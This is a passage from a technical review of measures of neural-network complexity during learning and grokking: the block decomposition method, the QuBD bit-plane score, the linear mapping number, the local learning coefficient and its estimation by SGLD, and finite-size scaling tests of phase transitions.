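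| Training data | Parameters | Entropy | BDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 872 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,872 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Handwritten digits | 21,632 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Pictures of clothing | 3,872 | 0.03–0.17 | 0.30–0.46 |
| Features from phone motion sensors | 4,544 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Digits with shuffled labels | 3,872 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.65–0.71 |
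| Random images and labels | 3,872 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.79 |

BDM clearly did better than entropy on digits and clothing, but not on random data. In an earlier version of the study, *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), entropy did slightly better than BDM in the random-data control, at 0.76–0.80 against 0.72–0.77. The researchers conclude that BDM's advantage comes from detecting structure that the network has learned.

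That may be right, but the advantage is not a reliable sign of learning. It was absent for the motion-sensor data, although networks trained on that data classified six activities with 74% accuracy. The BDM score itself is even less informative. A falling score does not show that a network has found a rule, because BDM followed the loss much more closely on random data, where networks could only memorise, than on clothing images, where they learned to classify 73% of the test images correctly.

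The advantage over entropy also shrinks as networks grow. There are only 65,536 possible 4-by-4 blocks. Once a matrix is large enough to contain nearly all of them, the sum of the table values is almost constant and only the counts $n_j$ still vary. Differences in the score then come almost entirely from block frequencies, as they do with entropy, rather than from the Turing machines.

### Extending the method to ordinary weights

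*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) extends BDM to networks with ordinary weights. Its method, QuBD, rounds every weight to one of 256 levels and writes it as eight binary digits. It then collects the first digits of all the weights into one grid, called a *bit-plane*, the second digits into another, and so on. With four digits instead of eight, the weights 4 and 13 would be 0100 and 1101, and their bit-planes would be (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). QuBD computes BDM for each plane and adds up the results. The researchers usually divide the total by the score of a network with random starting weights, so 100% means the network is no simpler than a random one.

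Separate planes reduce but do not remove the problem of running out of new blocks. Each plane contains fewer blocks than one long string of all the digits would, but the researchers estimate that about 2.4 million random weights are enough for 90% of all possible blocks to appear in a plane. QuBD also ignores information that the planes share, so it can overestimate complexity.

In 100 pretrained image models with up to 100 million parameters, the plane of first digits was simpler than in an untrained network, while the planes of later digits looked random. This difference can help in choosing how far to round the weights. In five models that the researchers examined more closely, only the top five planes had become noticeably simpler, and rounding the weights to between four and six bits reduced accuracy only slightly.

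As a measure of structure, the result is very sensitive to a few extreme weights. By default, QuBD clips the most extreme 0.1% of weights before it divides the range into levels. With this clipping, the median score of the first plane across the 100 models was 89%. It dropped to 78% with lighter clipping and to 35% with none. A single very large positive weight can stretch the range so far that nearly all other weights fall in the lower half and have the same first digit, which makes the plane look simple.

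Comparing the trained weights with a shuffled copy would help, since shuffling keeps the outliers but removes the arrangement. The researchers ran a related test by rearranging the weights of *convolutional* layers, which scan an image with small filters. Separating the weights of each filter raised the score by up to 12.5 percentage points in one model, while rearrangements that kept them together changed it by at most 1.6 points. At least some of the simplicity in that model therefore comes from how the weights are arranged within filters.

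Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also measured QuBD during training. In small networks that classify clothing, the score fell as test accuracy improved with more training data, and in one experiment it rose again when the network began to overfit. It is unclear how far the score fell. According to the paper, the largest network's score fell to about 5% of its initial value, but the tables list values near 96% for a quantity defined as the trained score divided by the random one, which would mean a fall of only 4%.

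Their grokking experiment trained a small network without attention on half the addition table modulo 97. The network fitted the training data within a few epochs and generalised after about 1,000. The score stayed high throughout the delay, began to fall once the loss on held-out examples had reached zero, and kept falling. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* found the same order, so the score gives no advance warning of generalisation. In the Pythia language models, too, the score of the first plane fell mainly after the loss had levelled off.

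### Why some curves start high and others low

These results seem to contradict those of DeMoss and colleagues. BDM and QuBD start high and fall, while the lossy measure starts low, rises and then falls. An invented matrix of 16 weights shows how both can be correct. Suppose its values before training, after memorising and after generalising are

$$
\begin{bmatrix}0.3&-0.1&0.2&0.4\\-0.2&0.4&-0.1&0.3\\0.1&0.2&-0.4&0.3\\-0.3&-0.1&-0.2&-0.1\end{bmatrix},\quad
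\begin{bmatrix}1.2&-0.9&0.8&2.2\\-2.1&1.9&-1.1&1.2\\1.9&0.9&-0.8&1.1\\-1.2&-2.1&-1.9&-1.2\end{bmatrix},\quad
\begin{bmatrix}2.1&-1.9&1.8&-2.2\\-2.2&2.1&-1.9&2.1\\1.9&-2.1&2.2&-1.8\\-1.8&2.2&-2.1&1.9\end{bmatrix}.
$$

A simplified BDM can use only the signs of the weights and cut the matrix into four 2-by-2 blocks. Each distinct block adds 4 bits to the total, plus $\log_2 n$ bits if it occurs $n$ times. Before training, the four blocks are all different, so the total is 16 bits. Memorising makes the weights larger but doesn't change their signs, so the total is still 16 bits. After generalisation, all four blocks are the same, and the total is 4 + 2 = 6 bits.

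For the lossy measure, suppose that rounding to whole numbers keeps the loss within the tolerance at all three stages. The rounded values lie between −2 and 2, so let a block take 9 bits, or 1 bit if it contains only zeros. Before training, every weight rounds to zero, so the weights take 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The memorised weights round to four different blocks, which take 36 bits. The final weights round to one block that occurs four times, which takes 9 + 2 = 11 bits.

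| Stage | Signs only, no loss test | Rounded within the loss tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 bits | 3 bits |
| Memorised | 16 bits | 36 bits |
| Generalised | 6 bits | 11 bits |

The starting weights are random, so they take many bits to describe exactly. But an untrained network is only guessing, and it would do about as well with every weight set to zero. In the experiments modulo 113, a network with all-zero weights would give each answer the same probability and have a loss of 4.73. A new network's loss is usually close to that, so the zeros are an acceptable replacement with a tolerance of 1.

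The same test keeps memorised answers, because removing them would raise the training loss. The lossy measure is therefore low for random weights but high for a network that has memorised random labels. It discards noise in the weights but not noise in the data, whereas sophistication would discard both. A rising curve can mean that a network is storing arbitrary facts, so only the later fall suggests that it has found a shorter description.

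### Counting linear mappings

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measure complexity without compressing a file. Many networks are built from pieces that are linear over part of their input range, as a curve can be built from straight segments. The *linear mapping number* estimates how many different linear computations a network performs on its data. It connects activations with weights, because the calculation starts from the activations of a hidden layer and examines what the later weights do to them:

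1. Take the activations for two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line, in 20 equal steps.
2. Record how each output changes along the way, and measure how well a straight line fits it. The fit, $r^2$, is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a symmetric curve such as a parabola. The average over all outputs is the *linear connectivity* of the pair.
3. Do this for all pairs of inputs and arrange the results in a table.
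4. Divide the absolute eigenvalues of the table by their sum and compute the entropy $S$ of these shares in bits. The linear mapping number is $2^S$.

The last step applies the effective rank formula to a table of connections instead of a table of activations. If the inputs form three equally large groups and the network is perfectly linear within each group but not at all between groups, the result is 3. A completely linear network scores 1, however large its weights are.

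Liu and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on exclusive-or for pairs of five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. In the addition task, this period ran from about step 200 to step 7,600. The network was nearly linear before training, so the measure started low, rose and then fell, as the lossy measure does. Like the lossy measure, it is unaffected by random digits in the weights unless they change what the network computes.

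The fall before generalisation had a strong linear relation with test loss, so it looks like a precursor only to someone watching test accuracy alone. Test loss would have shown the improvement at the same time. Only the first hidden layer showed the gradual change, while the scores for the embedding layer and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation. Most points on the line between two activations also do not correspond to any possible input, so the measure partly describes behaviour that never occurs in use.

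In the exclusive-or task, after the network had generalised, the number reached a low of about 15, rose unexpectedly to about 20 and then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two solutions. For each of the five digits, it could handle the four possible pairs separately, which takes 5 × 4 = 20 computations in total, or treat 0-1 and 1-0 as the same case, which takes 5 × 3 = 15. They did not examine the network's internal workings to check this, so it remains a hypothesis, but it is the most specific clue to an algorithm that any of these measures has provided.

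### What compressed size can show about an algorithm

A small compressed size can rule out a lookup table. In DeMoss and colleagues' addition task, storing arbitrary answers would take about 17,400 bits, or about 13,700 bits with a tolerance of 1 for each answer, again in natural-log units. A network that compresses to less than this must be using some regularity in the answers. A large compressed size doesn't show that the network is a lookup table, because the compressor may have missed the regularity.

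A guarantee about performance on new examples would be a stronger conclusion. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound in which the test error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the network's complexity. With 2,554 training examples, the bound is uninformative unless the network compresses to less than about 5,100 bits, and none of their networks gave a useful bound. A short program for addition modulo 113 would be much smaller than that, so most of a compressed network's size reflects how the network implements the algorithm, or the limits of the compressor.

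Compressed size also does not show which regularity a network uses. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds numbers using waves of five frequencies. A network that uses five other frequencies could compress to the same size, and so could one that multiplies instead of adding. To tell these networks apart, researchers have to examine what the weights compute, then alter the weights to confirm their findings.

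A simple solution can still be sensitive to small changes in its weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) estimated the volume of weight settings around a trained network that keep the loss low. In its grokking experiments, networks that generalised occupied only a small volume. The paper suggests that they generalise because they are simple, even though small changes to their weights do more damage.

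## The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weight settings around a trained network shrinks as the tolerated loss gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the LLC for individual trained networks and gave a practical way to estimate it. The estimate needs only the weights, the loss and some data, so researchers can compute it at any checkpoint without knowing what the network has learned.

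### How fast the volume shrinks

Let $w^*$ be a setting of the weights at which the loss has a local minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings with a loss less than $\varepsilon$ above that minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, Watanabe proved that

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The *multiplicity* $m$ is a whole number that adds a slowly changing correction when it is larger than 1.

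Four tiny examples show how this works. Each has one or two weights between −1 and 1, with the minimum at zero.

- If the loss is $w^2$, it is below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, a stretch of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The LLC is 1/2.
- If the loss is $w^4$, the stretch has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the LLC is 1/4.
- If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so the LLC is 1.
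- If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its area is $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$. The LLC is 1/2, and the logarithm gives a multiplicity of 2.

| Loss | LLC | Volume at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Volume at $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ | Shrinks by a factor of |
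|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 10 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 0.031 | 0.0000031 | 10,000 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | 1/2 | 1.3 | 0.032 | 42 |

A network with a lower LLC counts as simpler, because its weights need less precision. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerated error adds $\lambda$ bits to the description of the weights.

If every weight matters independently, as in the first and third examples, a network with $d$ weights has an LLC of $d/2$, which is just half the parameter count. Statisticians call such models *regular*. Neural networks are *singular*, partly because many weight settings produce the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Counting parameters doesn't account for this redundancy, and it would also give the last two rows of the table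 the same score.

Curvature, the steepness of the loss around the minimum, is also a poor guide to the LLC. A loss of $100w^2$ is a hundred times more sharply curved than $w^2$. Its low-loss region is ten times smaller at every tolerance but shrinks at the same rate, so both losses have an LLC of 1/2. A loss of $w^4$ and a weight that the network does not use both have zero curvature at the minimum, but $w^4$ adds 1/4 to the LLC and the unused weight adds nothing. Rescaling a ReLU neuron also changes the curvature without changing the function. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates affects the LLC.

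A low LLC does not guarantee a short algorithm. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight between 0 and 1 that blends the identity function with a random lookup table:

$$f(x) = w^8 \cdot \text{identity}(x) + (1 - w^8)\cdot\text{table}(x).$$

The LLC is 1/16 if the lookup table is the correct answer, because the squared error near $w = 0$ then grows as $w^{16}$, and 1/2 if the identity function is correct. The lookup table is therefore much simpler by this measure, although it has far higher Kolmogorov complexity. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made programs. But it shows that the LLC measures how easily a particular architecture can implement a solution.

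### Why a better but more complex solution can win

In Bayesian statistics, every setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it explains the $n$ training examples. The *free energy* of a region $W$ of weight space is

$$F_n(W) = -\log\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss and $\varphi$ is the probability assigned to each setting before seeing any data. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest total probability. Watanabe's formula for a region around a minimum $w^*$ is

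$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 30. Ignoring the smaller terms, with 1,000 examples the free energies are about 569 and 657, so the simple solution is more probable. With 10,000 examples they are about 5,092 and 4,776, so the complex one is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 3,230 examples. Beyond that point the complex solution is favoured because its advantage in loss grows in proportion to $n$, while its extra penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to $\log n$.

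In this formula, $n$ is the number of examples, not the number of training steps, so it stays fixed while a network groks. The formula describes probabilities over all weight settings, whereas ordinary training follows a single path. Nobody has proved that this path ends where the Bayesian probability is highest, so researchers who apply the theory to training rely partly on an analogy.

### Estimating the coefficient

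Measuring the volume directly is impossible with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander randomly around the checkpoint and record how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The average is over settings $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right).$$

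The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and the *localisation strength* $\gamma$ controls how strongly it stays near the checkpoint. Without the localisation term, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which works much like ordinary training with added noise:

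1. Start at the checkpoint's weights $w^*$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, then move the weights by
$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(-n\beta\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w^* - w)\right) + \text{noise},$$
where $\eta$ is the step size and also the variance of the noise.
3. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, recording the loss each time.
4. Discard the early part of the chain, called the *burn-in*, while the loss is still rising.
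5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by $n\beta$. Run several independent chains and average the results.

Each step takes about as much compute as a training step, but a curve requires many steps at every checkpoint. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used about 200 GPU hours for one language model with 3 million parameters.

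Lau and colleagues found that the step size was the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge. They recommend calculating the probability that a more exact sampler would accept each step, and keeping the average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps should be smaller. (In their appendix they recommend larger steps, evidently by mistake, since they attribute low acceptance to numerical error.) The burn-in also needs care, because even a slow upward drift in the loss can mean that the estimate is much too low. In their experiments they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

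Localisation involves a trade-off. If it is too weak, the chain can escape to a region with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, and the estimate can become negative. If it is too strong, the estimate mostly reflects the pull towards the checkpoint. For a loss of $aw^2$, a perfect sampler would give

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{an\beta}{an\beta + \gamma/2}$$

instead of 1/2. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, values that one study of large language models used, this is 0.48 for $100w^2$ but only 0.08 for $w^2$. Curvature, which has no effect on the true LLC, therefore affects the estimate.

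The theoretically recommended inverse temperature is $\beta = 1/\log n$, but this often makes sampling unstable on large datasets, so researchers choose a smaller $\beta$. The formula only partly cancels the effect of this choice, because fine details of the loss landscape affect sampling less at a higher temperature. For example, the loss $w^4 + 0.01w^2$ has an LLC of 1/2, since the squared term dominates very close to zero. With $n\beta = 30$, the sampler mostly visits points where $w^4$ dominates, and the estimate is about 0.26.

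The definition also applies only at a local minimum, and a network that is still learning is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by making the localisation strong enough, but this also distorts the estimates. It is safer to read a curve of these estimates as a record of how much random changes to the weights hurt performance, and to compare only values obtained with the same settings.

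### Tests against known values

The LLC is known exactly for *deep linear networks*, which multiply several weight matrices together with no non-linear function between them. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates were close to the theoretical values. This is good evidence for the estimator, although they had to tune its settings separately for each range of sizes.

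*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) found larger errors. For a product of two matrices with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank $r$, the theoretical LLC is $100r - 0.5r^2$. The fitted curve was $87.3r - 0.43r^2$ plus a constant, which has the right shape but coefficients that are 13–14% too small.

Polynomials of degree $d$ should have an LLC of about $d/2$, but the estimates were lower, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. The sampler was probably insensitive to the high powers. For example, $x^{100}$ is practically zero when $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so changing its coefficient barely affects the loss. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs makes different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials cannot agree on an entire interval. They can be equivalent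 on the training data, however, when their degree exceeds the number of training points (500), as the highest degrees did.

Nobody knows the true local learning coefficients of large language models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated values in the hundreds for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and they list these unrealistic values among the problems with current practice.

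### Stages of training in small transformers

Lau and colleagues ran the first training experiments on the image classifier ResNet18. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The LLC could therefore distinguish networks with the same training loss, which reached zero in most runs.

Hoogland and colleagues then looked at how the LLC changes within a single training run. They studied two transformers. The first was an attention-only language model with two layers. The second, with about 50,000 parameters, learned *in-context regression*. It saw pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, which was different every time, and had to predict the output for a new input. They smoothed each LLC curve and treated the places where it briefly levelled off as boundaries between stages. They then looked for changes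 in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
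| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero, the best guess without using the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to work out the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Becomes less accurate on unusually large inputs |

An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. It depends on first-layer heads that record the token before each position. The researchers found no significant change in either model during a fifth and final stage.

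The LLC fell in the language model's third stage and over the last two stages listed for the regression model. In the regression model, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero during this time, so the output stopped depending on many other weights. This may explain part of the fall. The theory's standard example, in which a more complex solution replaces a simpler one as data accumulates, covers only increases in the LLC.

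The stages were similar in runs with other random seeds, and measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries in the regression model. But the researchers drew the boundaries first and then tried a range of measurements, so some change was likely to turn up in most stages. They call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that they have not shown a causal connection. They also found that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. They detected this with a measurement designed for the circuit, not with the LLC.

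In later work, George Wang and others developed a *refined* LLC, which covers only one part of a network, such as a single attention head, or uses a different set of data. They used it to follow attention heads as they specialised. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals studied small transformers that learn to sort lists. Urdshals and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that some algorithmic abilities emerge at the same time as sharp changes in the LLC.

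### Grokking as a choice between basins

A *basin* is a region of weight space around a minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) argues that grokking is a move from a memorising basin with a higher LLC to a generalising basin with a lower one. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the loss terms in their free energies are nearly equal and the solution with the lower LLC is more probable.

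They trained networks with one hidden layer on 40% of the addition table modulo 53. Each hidden neuron squares its weighted sum, which makes the network simple enough to analyse with formulas. Across 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy hardly changed and accuracy on held-out examples climbed sharply. The LLC estimates used only the training data. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had reported similar results in 2023.

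The formulas support this account less well than the measurements do. For addition modulo $p$ with $K$ hidden neurons, each neuron has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. One combination of these has no effect, because scaling the input weights up can be offset by scaling the output weights down. The other $3p - 1$ directions each add 1/2, so a typical generalising solution has

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1).$$

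For memorisation, Cullen and colleagues assume that the first layer stays at its random starting values and only the output weights learn. They then derive

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1) \le \lambda \le \tfrac{1}{2}pK.$$

With $p = 53$ and the 1,024 neurons of the main experiment, the generalising solution has an LLC of 80,896, while the memorising one has an LLC between 2,783 and 27,136. The argument requires the generalising solution to have the lower LLC. However, the two formulas are not directly comparable, since the one for memorisation treats the first layer as fixed. The paper also allows that the generalising solution could have a lower LLC if many neurons were duplicates or unused. It would need fewer than 344 distinct neurons to fall below the upper limit for memorisation.

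Yet the final LLC estimates grew in proportion to the number of neurons, which suggests that wider networks do use their extra neurons. The value of 80,896 is also too high for the training loss. That loss depends on the weights only through 53 outputs for each of about 1,120 training pairs, or about 60,000 numbers, so by the same counting method the LLC can be at most about 30,000. The claim that memorising solutions have the higher LLC therefore depends on the measured curves.

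Cullen and colleagues describe the LLC as tracking the start of generalisation, and do not use it to forecast when generalisation will happen. The LLC peaked before accuracy jumped, but it also closely followed the loss on held-out examples, which takes much less computation to measure. An estimate of total curvature also peaked before the jump, and differed from the LLC only after the network had generalised, when curvature began to rise while the LLC kept falling. For the LLC peak to be an advance sign of generalisation, it would also have to be absent in networks that never generalise.

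Lakkapragada tested whether free energy determines how long grokking takes, using a formula for the speed of chemical reactions. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Whether a larger drop in free energy went with a shorter or longer delay depended on the task and the method. In the grokking networks, the fitted line sloped in the predicted direction but explained little of the variation. In a second set of small networks, the slope reversed when Lakkapragada changed how transitions were detected. The drop can be calculated only after the network has generalised, so it cannot be used to forecast the delay.

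Lakkapragada also mentions a case that goes against the basin account. On a task involving sine waves, a wide network that memorised had a lower LLC than a small model that generalised. However, the two models had different architectures, and the theory compares basins within a single architecture.

### From volume to description length

A solution that occupies a larger volume takes fewer bits to specify, so the LLC should be related to the length of a network's shortest description. Urdshals and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose a sender has $n$ independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly. The *redundancy* $R_n$ is the number of extra bits needed to transmit the examples compared with a code based on the true distribution. They prove that there is a two-part code with

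$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

The code works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture and on a finite list of distributions. Every distribution that the network can produce lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of one on the list.
2. Each distribution on the list gets a codeword. The larger the share of weight space that produces approximately this distribution, the shorter the codeword. If the share is $V(\varepsilon)$ out of a total volume of 1, the length is $\log 1/V(\varepsilon)$.
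3. The sender finds the distribution that best fits the examples, sends the codeword for the nearest one on the list, and then sends the examples encoded with that distribution.
4. The distance $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A finer list would make the codewords longer without shortening the rest of the message much, and a coarser list would waste bits on the examples.

Substituting $\varepsilon = a/n$, for a constant $a$, into the formula for the volume and taking the negative base-2 logarithm gives a leading term of LLC × log₂ $n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of examples. A regular model with 1,000 weights has an LLC of 500, so for a million examples this term is 500 × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 10,000 bits. For a singular model with as many weights but an LLC of 50, it is about 1,000 bits.

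This extends the minimum description length principle to neural networks, but the theorem only shows that a suitable code exists. It does not apply to file compressors or to rounding. For those, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. Rounding $d$ weights divides weight space into small cells. If the cell around the trained network is no larger in volume than the region where the loss rises by less than $\varepsilon$, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

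$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is only a rough guide, because the region may be long and thin, and a cell with a small enough volume may still not fit inside it.

Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to find the fewest rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They compared this number with the estimated LLC at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. The relation was nearly linear over much of training, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

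The linear fits do not cover all of training because they leave out some checkpoints where the relation bends. The researchers excluded everything after step 90,000 because training seemed to have become unstable, and at step 90,000 itself the rounding method failed for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters. Results also varied with the compression method. When the researchers approximated weight matrices with lower-rank ones, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its LLC kept rising. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare.

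The straight line is weaker evidence for the theory than its $R^2$ suggests. In most of the models, both the LLC and the number of rounding levels increased steadily during training, and plotting the levels against the training step gave similar curves. Any other quantity that rises steadily would also correlate well with either one. A better test would compare models that were trained with different settings but had reached the same step.

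The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the researchers found a straight line for the number of levels itself. With an LLC of 300, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight, far below what any practical rounding method needs. The experiment supports a link between the estimated LLC and sensitivity to rounding, which is plausible because both measure how much small changes to the weights raise the loss.

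### What the coefficient leaves out

Random digits in the weights don't change the LLC if they don't change the loss. The LLC is similar in this way to the lossy compression that DeMoss and colleagues used, and differs from scores that compress all the digits of the weights. This difference may be why Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' score fell late in Pythia's training, while the estimated LLC rose in most Pythia models.

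Like DeMoss and colleagues' measure, the LLC does not discard noise in the data. It should be high for a network that has memorised random labels, so it is not a two-sided measure.

The LLC depends on the activations only through their effect on the loss. If a layer carries information that the output does not use, changing the weights that produce it does not change the loss, so that information adds nothing to the LLC, although it could raise the layer's effective rank. The LLC, like compressed size, is not enough to determine which algorithm a network uses.

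Because the loss is an average over the data, an ability that matters for only a few tokens in a million hardly affects the LLC estimate. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages. A refined LLC computed on data that requires a particular ability could be more sensitive, but researchers would first need to know which ability to look for.

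## Testing whether a sudden change is a phase transition

A steep curve from one network is weak evidence of a phase transition, because smooth growth can look just as abrupt. In the model that Gning and Dohmatob solved, the strength $\theta$ of the useful feature grows roughly as $\theta' = \theta(1-\theta)$, in suitable units of time. If $\theta$ starts at one millionth of its final value, it takes 11.6 units to reach 10% of that value and only 4.4 more to reach 90%. A plot would show a long plateau and then a jump, even though the same equation holds throughout.

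A phase transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows, so testing for one requires comparing systems of different sizes. Suppose two systems, each with 100 particles, switch from one state to another as some setting changes by 0.02. With 1,600 particles each, the first switches within 0.005, while the second still needs 0.02. Only the first is approaching a phase transition. The second is a *crossover*, which *Exploring the phase diagram of dense and hot matter with HBT interferometry* (2026) distinguishes from a true transition.

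### What physicists measure

| Term | Meaning | Result that would count against a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Order parameter | A number that is small in one phase and large in the other, such as a magnet's average magnetisation | No such number changes except the test score that needs explaining |
| Control parameter | A setting that the experimenter varies, such as temperature | The change does not settle at one value as the system grows |
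| Susceptibility | How strongly the order parameter fluctuates or responds to a small push | Its peak levels off as the system grows |
| Finite-size scaling | A rule for how the curves from different sizes relate | The curves do not sharpen, or no common rescaling lines them up |
| Binder cumulant | A ratio that describes the shape of the order parameter's distribution | The curves for different sizes do not cross at a common point |

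The first row follows *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which argues that an order parameter is most convincing when it differs from the metric it is meant to explain.

Near a continuous transition, the order parameter $m$ of a system of size $L$ should follow

$$m(f,L) = L^{-\beta/\nu}\,\mathcal{F}\!\left[(f-f_c)\,L^{1/\nu}\right],$$

where $f$ is the control parameter, $f_c$ its critical value, and $\mathcal{F}$ a curve that all sizes share. The exponents $\beta$ and $\nu$ describe how the height and width of the change depend on size.

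The Binder cumulant is

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

with averages over many states of the system. In a strongly magnetised magnet, $m$ is close to $+M$ or $-M$, so $U = 1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. In a disordered magnet, $m$ follows a bell curve around zero and $U = 0$. At $f_c$ the argument of $\mathcal{F}$ is zero for every size, and the factor $L^{-\beta/\nu}$ cancels in the ratio. The curves for all sizes therefore cross there. In a simulated field theory, *Many-body chaos near a thermal phase transition* (2019) found a crossing at 0.604 ± 0.004, close to the known value of 0.610.

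At a *first-order* transition, the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils, and the two phases can coexist. At a *continuous* transition, it changes without a jump, but its fluctuations grow without limit.

### A finite-size test of grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied these tests to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They use the modulus $p$ as the system size and the fraction $f$ of the addition table that the network trains on as the control parameter. They trained a two-layer transformer for each combination of 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random seeds per combination, for 6,500 runs in total.

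The order parameter comes from the activations just before the output layer, averaged over token positions and measured on held-out pairs. It compares the five largest eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of their covariance with all the others:

$$m = \ln\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_5}{\lambda_6+\dots+\lambda_{128}}.$$

If five directions account for 90% of the variance, $m = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and if the variance is spread evenly over all 128, $m \approx -3.2$. Each run's value is an average over the last 40 measurements, so it describes the end of training.

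As $p$ grew, $m$ rose more steeply with $f$. The Binder curves crossed near $f = 0.39$. A second sweep used six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven values of $f$ from 0.36 to 0.46. In that sweep, the estimated crossing was $f = 0.418$, and the spread of the crossing estimates fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

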